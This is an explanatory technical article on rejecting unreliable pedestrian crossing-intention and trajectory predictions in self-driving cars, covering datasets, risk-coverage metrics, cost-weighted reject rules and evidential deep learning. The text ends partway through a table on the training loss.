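# Using predicted uncertainty to reject unreliable pedestrian intention and trajectory predictions in autonomous vehicles

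## Pedestrian prediction and the idea of rejecting a prediction

Pedestrian prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates what people near the road will do over the next few seconds. The car needs these estimates because if it waits to brake until someone has left the kerb, it may not stop in time. Some estimates are wrong, so some systems also compute an uncertainty score for each prediction and reject, or withhold, the most uncertain ones. Rejection changes only which predictions the car acts on, not the predictions themselves, so its value depends on how well the score identifies the wrong ones.

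### From the camera to the brakes

If a woman is standing at the kerb forty metres ahead of a car travelling at a constant 50 km/h, the car will reach her in just under three seconds.

Self-driving software typically handles a pedestrian in four stages. Detection finds her in the camera image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around her; a laser scanner can add her distance. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame to build a short history of her movement. Prediction combines that history with other measurements, such as the car's own speed, to estimate what she will do. Planning then chooses the car's path and speed. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes planners that use the predicted paths to rule out manoeuvres that could end in a collision. According to the survey, Waymo keeps these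 stages as separate modules so that it can test each alone, while Tesla uses a single network to forecast directly from video.

Rejection happens after prediction and before planning. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no prediction to reject. When the software rejects a prediction, it keeps the pedestrian's bounding box and track, so the planner can still use the pedestrian's position.

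### Whether she will cross, and where she will be

A prediction about a pedestrian can take two forms. The first is crossing intention, where a model estimates the probability that the pedestrian will cross. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) uses the standard set-up, in which the model receives 16 video frames, about half a second, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds after the last frame.

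In pedestrian prediction, "intention" can refer either to wanting to cross or to actually crossing. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) separates intention, a state of mind that cannot be observed directly, from action, which a camera records. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* includes 519 pedestrians who meant to cross and did, 894 (almost half) who meant to cross but did not, and 429 who did not mean to cross. Many models described as predicting intention are trained on whether pedestrians cross. *TrEP* (Zhang, Tian and Ding, 2023), for example, used crossing labels as a substitute for intention on two of its three data sets. A low probability from such a model may mean that a pedestrian does not want to cross, or that she does but is waiting for the car to pass.

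The second form is trajectory prediction, which forecasts a road user's positions at several future moments, either on an overhead map or as boxes in the camera image. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses a common format, predicting twelve positions over 2.4 seconds from eight observed over 1.6 seconds. The same past can lead to several futures. The woman may stay put, step out or walk off along the pavement, and a single averaged path would put her somewhere between these, where she is unlikely to go. Many models therefore output several possible paths with a probability for each.

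A predicted spread of positions can be converted into a probability that the pedestrian will be in the car's way. Herman, Wagner and colleagues (2020) did this in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving*, a study from the car-parts company Bosch, by computing how much of the spread fell inside the strip of road that the car was about to use.

### How far ahead the car has to look

Zhang and colleagues argue for predicting intention because trajectory predictions don't reach far enough ahead. They write that pedestrian trajectory predictions commonly cover only the next one to two seconds, because people change what they are doing and small position errors add up from step to step. Human drivers need at least three seconds to plan around a pedestrian. For the woman at the kerb, a two-second forecast ends almost a second before the car reaches her.

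Rasouli and colleagues add that models that predict from past motion react to a crossing that has already begun. These models have no motion to extrapolate when a pedestrian is standing still, and someone at a bus stop who steps into the road to look for the bus can be mistaken for a person crossing.

Some measurements support the figure of three seconds. Herman and colleagues examined 2,238 occasions on which a pedestrian crossed in front of their test car in southern Germany. For each, they computed the smallest time gap, meaning the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed, while the pedestrian was in its path. The median was 2.84 seconds, and the middle half of the cases lay between 2.09 and 3.92. They concluded that a car should predict at least three seconds ahead, compared with one to two for automatic emergency braking. Actors accounted for about 40% of the crossings,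 and the traffic was all German, so the exact number may not hold elsewhere. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) gives a similar figure based on stopping time. A surprised driver with legally required brakes needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. A computer should react faster, but it also needs time to brake more gently, because passengers will not want every stop to be an emergency stop.

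The other half of the argument, that intention models can look further ahead than trajectory models, has weaker support. Herman and colleagues forecast positions up to four seconds ahead. They accepted more false alarms at longer horizons (15% at four seconds against 2.5% at one) because an early reaction is gentle and the car can correct it. Most crossing models have been tested on the same short horizon. Of 40 papers that Vinkestijn and You counted, 14 tested beyond two seconds and only seven reached four. The available results get worse as models predict further ahead. One model's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed crossers, fell from 0.84 at one second to 0.61 at four.

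There is still good reason to expect early signs of a crossing. Vinkestijn and You checked what pedestrians in the PIE recordings were doing four seconds beforehand. Among those who went on to cross, 73% had their head turned to the road, against 37% of the others. Only 38% of those who crossed were moving towards the road, against 30% of the others. A model that uses only positions therefore has little information about a crossing four seconds ahead, however well it extrapolates.

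### The recordings behind the results

Most published results on predicting pedestrian crossing come from three collections of dashcam video. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* has 346 clips of five to ten seconds, with boxes around pedestrians and labels for behaviour such as walking, stopping or looking. PIE has over six hours of driving in Toronto and an intention score for each of its 1,842 pedestrians. Rasouli and colleagues obtained the scores by showing people short clips and asking "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" PSI (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 196 encounters of 15 seconds. For each encounter, 9 to 24 licensed drivers marked every frame as "Cross", "Not Cross" or "Not Sure" and wrote down their reasons.

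The usual datasets for trajectory prediction are nuScenes and Argoverse, which contain maps and the tracks of road users recorded by sensor-equipped cars in cities. Herman and colleagues note that both mainly cover the paths of vehicles and include few encounters between a pedestrian and a car. Shifts, from the Russian company Yandex, also covers vehicles, and its test set deliberately includes places and weather that are missing from its training set. The evidence about uncertainty in trajectory prediction is therefore mostly about cars. Pedestrians don't have to keep to lanes as cars do, so an uncertainty score that works for cars may fail for pedestrians.

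### Which models lead

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 for predicting crossings at the standard range of one to two seconds ahead are mostly transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to relate to each other. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) forecasts the pedestrian's path and the car's speed, then uses both to predict whether the person will cross. It achieved the best results on the three most widely used crossing data sets. Its successor, *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), adds a graph of the scene. Li and colleagues' transformer reached 93% accuracy on JAAD when the test included about 2,100 extra pedestrians who do not cross, but 74% without them. Its inputs were human-made labels for things like gaze and gesture, which a car would have to estimate itself and would sometimes get wrong.

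Vinkestijn and You had the best results on PIE for predictions two to four seconds ahead. They combined TrEP, which uses only bounding boxes and the car's speed, with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random pedestrian who crosses above a random one who doesn't; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At three seconds, the combination scored 0.89 and TrEP alone scored 0.87.

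Results for trajectories are more mixed. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list Trajectron++, S2TNet and Waymo's MultiPath++ among the top performers. Trajectron++ represents road users as a graph, S2TNet is a transformer, and MultiPath++ predicts paths relative to learned reference points. For pedestrians seen from a car, *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) compares several models at a 1.5-second horizon. SGNet, which estimates intermediate goals, had the smallest error on PIE, JAAD and the paper's own recordings of Indian streets.

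High scores like these hold for recordings that resemble the training data. Vinkestijn and You also trained models on PIE alone and tested them on JAAD. At three and four seconds, TrEP's AUROC dropped to 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The vision-language model on its own did better, at 0.57 and 0.63, though JAAD has only 59 test cases at four seconds. Both datasets are dashcam video of ordinary city streets and would probably look similar to a person.

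### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the event itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would reduce it.

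The PIE dataset contains examples of aleatoric uncertainty. The people who labelled it could not tell whether certain pedestrians wanted to cross. Some of these pedestrians stood near the kerb absorbed in a phone, and others stood where a bus stop adjoined a crossing. If the woman at the kerb is one of these cases, thousands more clips of people with phones will not help predict what she is about to do, because she may not have decided.

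Epistemic uncertainty should be high when, for example, a model trained only in Toronto meets a street with no signals or crosswalks, where people pause halfway and turn back. Bokkasam and colleagues filmed such streets in India. The best of eight existing crossing models scored an AUROC of 0.71 there, compared with 0.86 on PIE. Their data set has its own training portion, so the loss is not all epistemic and probably also reflects people whose next move is hard to foresee.

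A single case can also show signs of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For a child crossing with an adult, Zhang and colleagues' model output a probability of 0.5 and the highest possible uncertainty. They suggest that the training data included too few children, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. But when they reviewed the video, they also found that the pedestrians and the driver were still negotiating who would go first, which points to aleatoric uncertainty.

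The boundary also depends on the model's inputs. If a model receives only bounding boxes, a woman looking at the traffic and a woman looking at her phone may look identical, and more box data will not distinguish them. A model that also receives head direction has less of this uncertainty about the same woman.

### Why a high probability can mean little

The simplest uncertainty score is the probability that the model already outputs. It works tolerably for the woman with the phone, since a probability near 0.5 describes her fairly. It can fail badly in unfamiliar scenes because of how networks produce probabilities.

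A network that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross usually computes one raw score for "crosses" and one for "does not cross", then converts the two into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of crossing is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the "crosses" score minus the "does not cross" score. Suppose a very simple network has learned that $d$ is proportional to how fast a person moves towards the road. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, $d$ is 2 and the probability is 0.88. If someone approaches on an electric scooter at 4.5 metres per second, a speed that never occurred in training, the same rule gives $d = 6$ and a probability of 0.998. The rider may be about to turn along the kerb, as scooter riders often do, but the network has no data on scooters and the formula does not account for that. Real networks are more complicated, but nothing in this conversion makes the probability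 fall back towards 0.5 when an input is unlike the training data.

### A predictor and a rule

Ruggieri and Pugnana define a model that can reject as a pair $(f, g)$. The predictor $f$ produces an answer for every input $x$. The selection function $g$ produces 1 or 0:

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, $g$ usually compares a score with a threshold. The two parts can be developed separately, so an engineer can leave a crossing model unchanged and change only the rule for when to use its predictions.

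The function $g$ can output 0 for two reasons. Ambiguity rejection withholds a prediction when the evidence is balanced, as it is for the woman with the phone. Novelty rejection withholds one when the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, as with the scooter. If the training examples form two clouds of points with a line between them, crossers on one side and non-crossers on the other, ambiguous cases lie close to the line. Novel cases lie far from both clouds and may also lie far from the line, where the model's probability is most extreme. A rule that uses only that probability will not reject novel cases that lie far from the line.

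Some systems therefore measure novelty separately. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector based on Mahalanobis distance to its crossing model. This distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, relative to the data's spread in that direction. An input can be far from the centre by this measure whatever probability the model assigns to it.

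Even together, the two rules will miss some errors. Ruggieri and Pugnana divide epistemic uncertainty further, into uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about whether it is the right kind of model. Novelty rejection addresses only the first. For example, a model whose only input is bounding boxes can output a probability of 0.95 in an ordinary scene and be wrong because the deciding clue was a red light.

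A rule can also reject too many predictions. One that withheld every prediction about anyone near a kerb would let through very few mistakes, but it would be useless because those are the people the car most needs predictions about. Mirzabagheri, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Navigating Uncertainty* that self-driving cars often allow for uncertainty about pedestrians by slowing down, which is safer but disrupts traffic. The error rate among the predictions a rule keeps therefore means little without its coverage, the share of predictions it keeps.

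## How a rejection threshold works and how it is scored

### Coverage and selective risk

If a test recording has $N$ pedestrians and $x_i$ is the model's input for pedestrian $i$, coverage is the average of the selection function $g$, which is 1 for a kept prediction and 0 for a withheld one:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)$$

Selective risk is the average loss among the predictions that the rule keeps:

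$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)}$$

The loss $\ell$ compares the prediction $f(x_i)$ with what the pedestrian did, $y_i$. Most studies set it to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes selective risk the error rate among the kept predictions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined selective risk and coverage and called the tension between them the risk-coverage trade-off.

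They also showed that a system can avoid all errors by keeping a prediction only if every model that fits the training data gives the same answer. The guarantee assumes that at least one of the models under consideration is right about every case. No other error-free method keeps more predictions. But if the models separate two classes with a straight line, any error-free method must reject everything for some distributions of cases. Pedestrian behavior is too irregular to meet the assumption, so a usable crossing model has to allow some errors.

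Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual way of setting a threshold. The engineer computes uncertainty scores on recordings that the model did not train on and, for a coverage of 90%, sets the threshold at the value that 90% of the scores fall below. Using the training recordings could give a misleading threshold, because the model has already fitted them. Coverage may still differ from 90% on streets where the scores tend to be higher or lower. Some methods add a statistical guarantee to this step.

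### Ten predictions

The table below lists ten made-up predictions, sorted from most to least certain. The model predicts "crossing" when its probability $p$ is above 0.5. The uncertainty score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is the model's estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

| Pedestrian | $p$ | Prediction | What happened | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | crossing | crossed | 0.02 | right |
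| 2 | 0.03 | not crossing | did not cross | 0.03 | right |
| 3 | 0.05 | not crossing | crossed | 0.05 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.93 | crossing | crossed | 0.07 | right |
| 5 | 0.10 | not crossing | did not cross | 0.10 | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | crossing | crossed | 0.15 | right |
| 7 | 0.20 | not crossing | did not cross | 0.20 | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | crossing | did not cross | 0.30 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.38 | not crossing | did not cross | 0.38 | right |
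| 10 | 0.55 | crossing | did not cross | 0.45 | wrong |

Without rejection, three of the ten predictions are wrong, so the risk is 30%. Rejecting the two most uncertain predictions, those for pedestrians 9 and 10, removes one right and one wrong prediction. Two of the remaining eight are wrong, so the risk falls to 25%. Rejecting the four most uncertain leaves one error in six predictions, a risk of 17%. Lowering the threshold to reject one more prediction at a time gives the whole risk-coverage curve. The last column of the next table is for a different curve, the retention curve, which is described below.

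| Coverage | Wrong among kept | Selective risk | Retention-curve error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 80% | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Rejecting more predictions does not always lower the risk. As coverage falls from 70% to 30%, the risk rises from 14% to 33%, because the rule discards correct predictions but keeps the confident but wrong prediction about pedestrian 3.

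Ten cases are far too few for a real test. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, advises against interpreting a risk computed from fewer than 50 accepted cases. Pedestrian tests can quickly fall below that number. Rejecting a fifth of Vinkestijn and You's 59 JAAD cases at four seconds would leave 47.

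Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the best possible curve. An ideal score would rate all of a model's errors as more uncertain than its correct predictions. If the model's accuracy without rejection is $a$, its accuracy would then be 100% at any coverage up to $a$, and $a$ divided by the coverage beyond that. For the ten pedestrians, $a$ is 0.7, so an ideal score would give no errors at 70% coverage and a risk of 12.5% at 80% coverage, which is half the actual risk.

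Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between real and ideal curves partly to aleatoric uncertainty, since no score can be used to predict which undecided pedestrians the model will get wrong. The other causes they give are a model too weak for the task, a score that ranks cases badly, small test sets, and practical problems such as conditions that change after training.

Recalibration, a common remedy for overconfidence, does little to improve the ordering. Temperature scaling, a typical method, divides the difference between the network's raw scores by a constant before converting it into a probability. With a constant of 2, pedestrian 1's probability would fall from 0.98 to about 0.88 and pedestrian 3's would rise from 0.05 to about 0.19. All ten pedestrians would stay in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve would not change. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on images and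 text, scores that drew on richer features or on several models improved the ordering.

### The retention curve

The *Shifts* benchmark (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses a different curve, the retention curve. It replaces each rejected prediction with the true answer, then averages the error over all the cases, including the replaced ones. With four of the ten predictions rejected, the one remaining error counts as one in ten, whereas selective risk counts it as one in six. Because a replaced prediction adds no error, the retention curve never rises as the rule rejects more.

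Malinin and colleagues present rejection as a partnership in which the model can consult a human who is always right. That may suit machine translation, another task in their benchmark, where a service can pass a difficult sentence to a translator. A car three seconds from a pedestrian has no such human to consult. If it rejects its prediction, it still has no reliable estimate of what the pedestrian will do, and whatever it does instead may be wrong or may hold up traffic. Because the retention curve assumes that rejected predictions are replaced with correct answers, it shows a best case for what rejection can achieve.

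The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Malinin and colleagues point out that the area can shrink either because the model makes fewer errors or because its uncertainty score picks them out better. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derived how the two combine:

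$$\text{area} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy without rejection, and $A$ is the AUROC for error detection, which is the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. In the example, $A$ is 0.71 and the area is 0.105. Even an uncertainty score that ranked every wrong prediction above every right one would leave an area of 0.045, because the model is wrong three times in ten.

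A model can do well on this measure even if its uncertainty scores are useless. A model that is right 90% of the time but has random uncertainty scores has an area of 0.050, while a model that is right 80% of the time and whose scores have an AUROC of 0.8 has an area of 0.052. The first model ranks slightly better, although using its scores to reject errors would work no better than rejecting predictions at random.

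Malinin and colleagues recognised that accuracy can dominate the area under the first curve, so they added a second curve based on F1. At each threshold, F1 combines the share of kept predictions that are acceptable with the share of acceptable predictions that are kept. Traub and colleagues found a flaw in this curve too. With a perfect uncertainty score, the area under it rises with accuracy only up to about 56% and then falls. By their formula, a model that is right 56% of the time can reach 0.71, while one that is never wrong gets 0.61, because every prediction rejected from the second model is a good one.

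### Comparing one score with another

The most common summary in this literature is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to confident errors. Such an error stays among the kept predictions until few others remain to dilute it. For the ten pedestrians, the average of the ten risks is 0.187, of which the error about pedestrian 3 contributes 0.143. In the retention curve, an error's weight grows only in proportion to its place in the ranking.

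On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC favoured one method over another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. A few of the better method's 446 errors, on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels, were enough to reverse the order. They then compared 13 uncertainty scores on six image data sets. When they replaced AURC with the retention-style area, the three best scores changed on five of the six. No score beat the network's plain highest probability across all the experiments.

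AURC's extra weight on confident errors is less clearly a fault for a car, because a rejection rule most needs to catch confident misses, where the model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian won't cross. But AURC gives the same weight to a confident prediction of "crossing" for someone who stays on the pavement. The extra weight would also magnify labelling mistakes, which is a concern for intention labels like PIE's that rest on viewers' judgement.

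Some networks learn during training when to decline, so they have no adjustable threshold. Each has a single coverage and a single risk, so there is no area under a risk-coverage curve to compute. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models that can decline to answer, compares such a system with one that thresholds a score by adjusting the threshold until both have the same coverage. The same method would work for models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

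### Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

For error detection, AUROC compares the uncertainty of wrong predictions with that of right ones. The ten pedestrians give 21 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty in 15 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Nearly all of the other six pairs involve pedestrian 3.

AUROC does not measure how often the model is right, as Traub and colleagues note. A poor model whose errors are easy to spot can have a higher AUROC than a good model whose few errors are subtle. Rabanser and Papernot add that a method with a better AUROC can still have a worse accuracy-coverage curve.

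For OOD detection, AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, regardless of whether the predictions are right. Suppose pedestrians 1 and 3 were riding electric scooters, which never appeared in training, and the model was very certain about both but right only about pedestrian 1. Its uncertainty score ranks a scooter rider above a familiar pedestrian in only one of 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.06. A novelty detector that outputs 1 for the two riders and 0 for everyone else has a perfect AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for error detection, with ties counted as half, is only 0.60, because it would withhold the correct prediction about pedestrian 1 and miss the errors about pedestrians 8 and 10, who looked like everyone else in the training data.

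Malinin and colleagues found a milder version of this split in the weather part of Shifts, where an ensemble of ten models predicted the type of precipitation. They compared the ensemble's overall uncertainty with the disagreement among its members, which reflects only epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement was much better for detecting unfamiliar climates, with an AUROC of about 0.84 against 0.66. Overall uncertainty was slightly better for detecting errors, with an F1 area of 58.2% against 57.0%, presumably because many errors come from weather that is hard to predict even in a familiar climate. In their vehicle task, scores that were useful for rejecting errors were hardly better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar cities.

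A high AUROC for OOD detection is therefore no evidence that a rejection rule will remove errors. Novelty still matters for autonomous vehicles because the error rate measured on a test set may not hold in places unlike those in the test set.

### What each mistake costs

All the measures so far count all errors equally. The error about pedestrian 3 is the dangerous one, because the model predicted "not crossing" and the person stepped out. The errors about pedestrians 8 and 10 would have made the car stop unnecessarily.

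Research on rejection began with Chow's work on machines that read worn or badly printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), he weighted the consequences of each decision in advance, so that some errors could count more than others, and chose the decision with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form. The system finds the answer with the smallest expected loss, then withholds it if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to withholding.

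Suppose that $p$ is the probability that the pedestrian crosses, a miss costs $M$, a needless stop costs $S$ and withholding costs $W$. The expected costs of the three options are:

- predicting "not crossing": $pM$
- predicting "crossing": $(1-p)S$
- withholding: $W$

Withholding is cheapest when $pM > W$ and $(1-p)S > W$, which is the same as

$$\frac{W}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{W}{S}.$$

With illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss, 2 for a needless stop and 1 for withholding a prediction, the rule withholds whenever $p$, the predicted probability of crossing, is between 0.01 and 0.5. The car acts on a "crossing" prediction when $p$ is above 0.5, but acts on a "not crossing" prediction only when $p$ is below 0.01.

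If the two errors carry the same penalty, the rejection region is symmetric around $p = 0.5$. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule as withholding a prediction when the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is below a threshold $t$. With a penalty of 5 for either error and 1 for withholding, $t$ is 0.8, so the rule withholds predictions when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The example of ten pedestrians above used this kind of rule, which kept the prediction for pedestrian 3, whose $p$ was 0.05.

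The costs also change which prediction is the most doubtful. When they are equal, it is the one with $p = 0.5$. With costs of 100 and 2, the expected loss of the best available answer peaks at a $p$ of about 0.02, where it reaches 1.96. If withholding cost more than that, the car should never withhold. Raising the cost of withholding from 1 to 1.5 lowers the upper edge of the rejection region from 0.5 to 0.25, but moves the lower edge only from 0.01 to 0.015.

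The next table applies these costs to the ten pedestrians.

| Rule | Predictions withheld | Error rate among kept | Misses kept | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 30% | 1 | 104 |
| Withhold the two most uncertain | 2 | 25% | 1 | 104 |
| Withhold the four most uncertain | 4 | 17% | 1 | 104 |
| Cost rule | 5 | 40% | 0 | 9 |

Rejecting by ordinary uncertainty nearly halves the error rate but does not lower the total cost, because all the errors it removes are needless stops. The cost rule has the highest error rate of the four but withholds the one prediction that could have led to a collision. However, its advantage depends partly on the chosen costs. Withholding all ten predictions would give a total cost of 10, only one more than the cost rule, so the model contributes very little under these costs.

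An evaluation can avoid the problem by giving worse errors a larger loss $\ell$. With a loss of 100 for a miss and 2 for a needless stop, selective risk rises from 10.4 to 16.7 when the rule withholds the four most uncertain predictions, although the error rate falls. Traub and colleagues say a good measure must allow other losses. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), a statistical study of AURC, gives a related reason to use them, which is that accuracy often misleads when one class is much rarer than the other. Crossing datasets such as PIE have this imbalance, with far fewer people who cross than who don't. Reporting misses and needless stops separately at each coverage would be simpler still.

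Penalizing errors does not help if every error carries the same penalty. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), each right answer earns $1-\tau$, each wrong answer loses $\tau$, and withholding earns nothing. With $\tau$ at 0.75, withholding predictions for the four most uncertain pedestrians raises the average score from −0.05 to 0.05, but the miss is still among the accepted predictions.

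Costs can be hard to state when one is a delay and another an injury. Designers can instead set a maximum selective risk and keep as many predictions as possible, or set the coverage and minimise the risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as explicit costs, which is to withhold the cases with the highest expected loss. Designers must still decide how much worse a miss is than a needless stop, because the expected loss depends on that ratio.

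The cost rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Recalibration leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, but it matters here because the rule compares $p$ with fixed numbers. The lower edge is the hardest to check. Among 300 pedestrians with a true crossing probability of 0.01, only about three will cross, so a test set the size of PIE gives little evidence about whether a model's 0.01 should have been 0.03.

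## Evidential learning for crossing intention

Evidential learning is meant to reduce the overconfidence that ordinary networks can have in unfamiliar scenes. It trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, from which the software computes a probability and an uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to crossing intention in TrEP, published in June 2023. They wrote that no other crossing model at the time used uncertainty as an input or an output. They tested TrEP only on pedestrians, using the PIE, JAAD and PSI datasets.

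### From bounding boxes to evidence

For each frame, TrEP receives the corners of the pedestrian's bounding box and information about the car's motion, but not the image itself. PIE gives the motion as speed, and JAAD gives it as a label for the driver's action. PSI has no record of the car's motion, so there the model receives only the boxes.

The software also computes the centre of each box. The centre is the average of the corners, so it contains no new information, yet adding it raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.91 on PIE, from 0.79 to 0.87 on JAAD and from 0.72 to 0.80 on PSI. Adding the box's area and the ratio of its sides helped slightly on PSI and hurt slightly on the other two datasets.

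A first layer condenses each frame's measurements into eight numbers. The software adds a code that marks the frame's place in the sequence; accuracy was one or two points lower without it. A very small transformer, with one layer for PIE and PSI and two for JAAD, then compares every frame with every other and updates each frame's numbers with a weighted mix of the rest. The software joins the results end to end, giving 120 numbers for a 15-frame PSI clip, and a last layer turns them into one raw score for "crossing" and one for "not crossing".

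Zhang and colleagues trained one version of TrEP that converts these scores into probabilities in the ordinary way. The evidential version instead passes each score through ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The two results are the evidence, $e_k$, and the rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

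$K$ is the number of classes. With two classes, $S$ is the total evidence plus 2, and the uncertainty $u$ falls from 1, when there is no evidence, towards 0 as evidence grows.

| Evidence for crossing | Evidence for not crossing | $S$ | Probability of crossing | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 9 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

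The first and last rows have the same probability but very different uncertainties. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls the first case "balanced and uncertain" and the last "balanced and certain". The first row would describe a pedestrian unlike any in the training data, and the last a familiar kind of pedestrian who crosses about half the time. An ordinary classifier outputs 0.5 for both.

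### What the evidence stands for

The method comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, who built it on subjective logic. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes subjective logic as an extension of probability theory that can express "I don't know". In this framework, the values of $\alpha$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. With two classes it is a curve over the possible values of the crossing probability $p$, and its height is proportional to

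$$p^{\,e_{\text{cross}}}\,(1-p)^{\,e_{\text{not}}}$$

With no evidence, the curve is flat, so every crossing probability is equally plausible. With 18 units of evidence for "not crossing", the curve is concentrated near 0 and has a mean of 0.05. With nine units for each outcome, it peaks at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.11.

Evidence therefore works like a count of observations. A statistician who started with the flat curve and then saw 18 similar pedestrians, none of whom crossed, would arrive at the curve in the third row. The network does not count pedestrians, however. Its last layer outputs the evidence, and the amount depends on how that layer was trained.

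Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the benefit of evidential learning by rotating an image of a handwritten 1 step by step and testing two networks that had not learned to handle rotated digits. The standard network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

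### The training loss

For each training clip, TrEP's loss has three terms:

$$L = \sum_{k}(y_k - p_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_{k}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\boldsymbol\alpha)\,\|\,D(\mathbf 1)\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The first term is the squared error, which falls as the probability moves towards the correct class. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as the total evidence grows and so encourages the network to output more evidence when it is right. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the variance term is always smaller than the error term, so accuracy takes priority over reducing the variance. They also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced too much evidence and less stable results.

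The third term penalizes the curve for being close to certain when the evidence is misleading. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, to compare the curve with the flat one that means "I do not know". Sensoy and colleagues added it because a network can learn misleading evidence. For example, it may treat a large circle as a sign of the digit 0 even when the circle is part of a 6, if the training data contain few such sixes. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero when the network could not classify a case correctly. They removed the correct class's evidence before computing the penalty, so only evidence for the wrong class is penalized. They also raised the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, since a full penalty from the start could push the network toward the flat curve too early.

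The next table works out this loss, at full weight, for a pedestrian who crosses.

| Evidence for crossing | Evidence for not crossing | Squared error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
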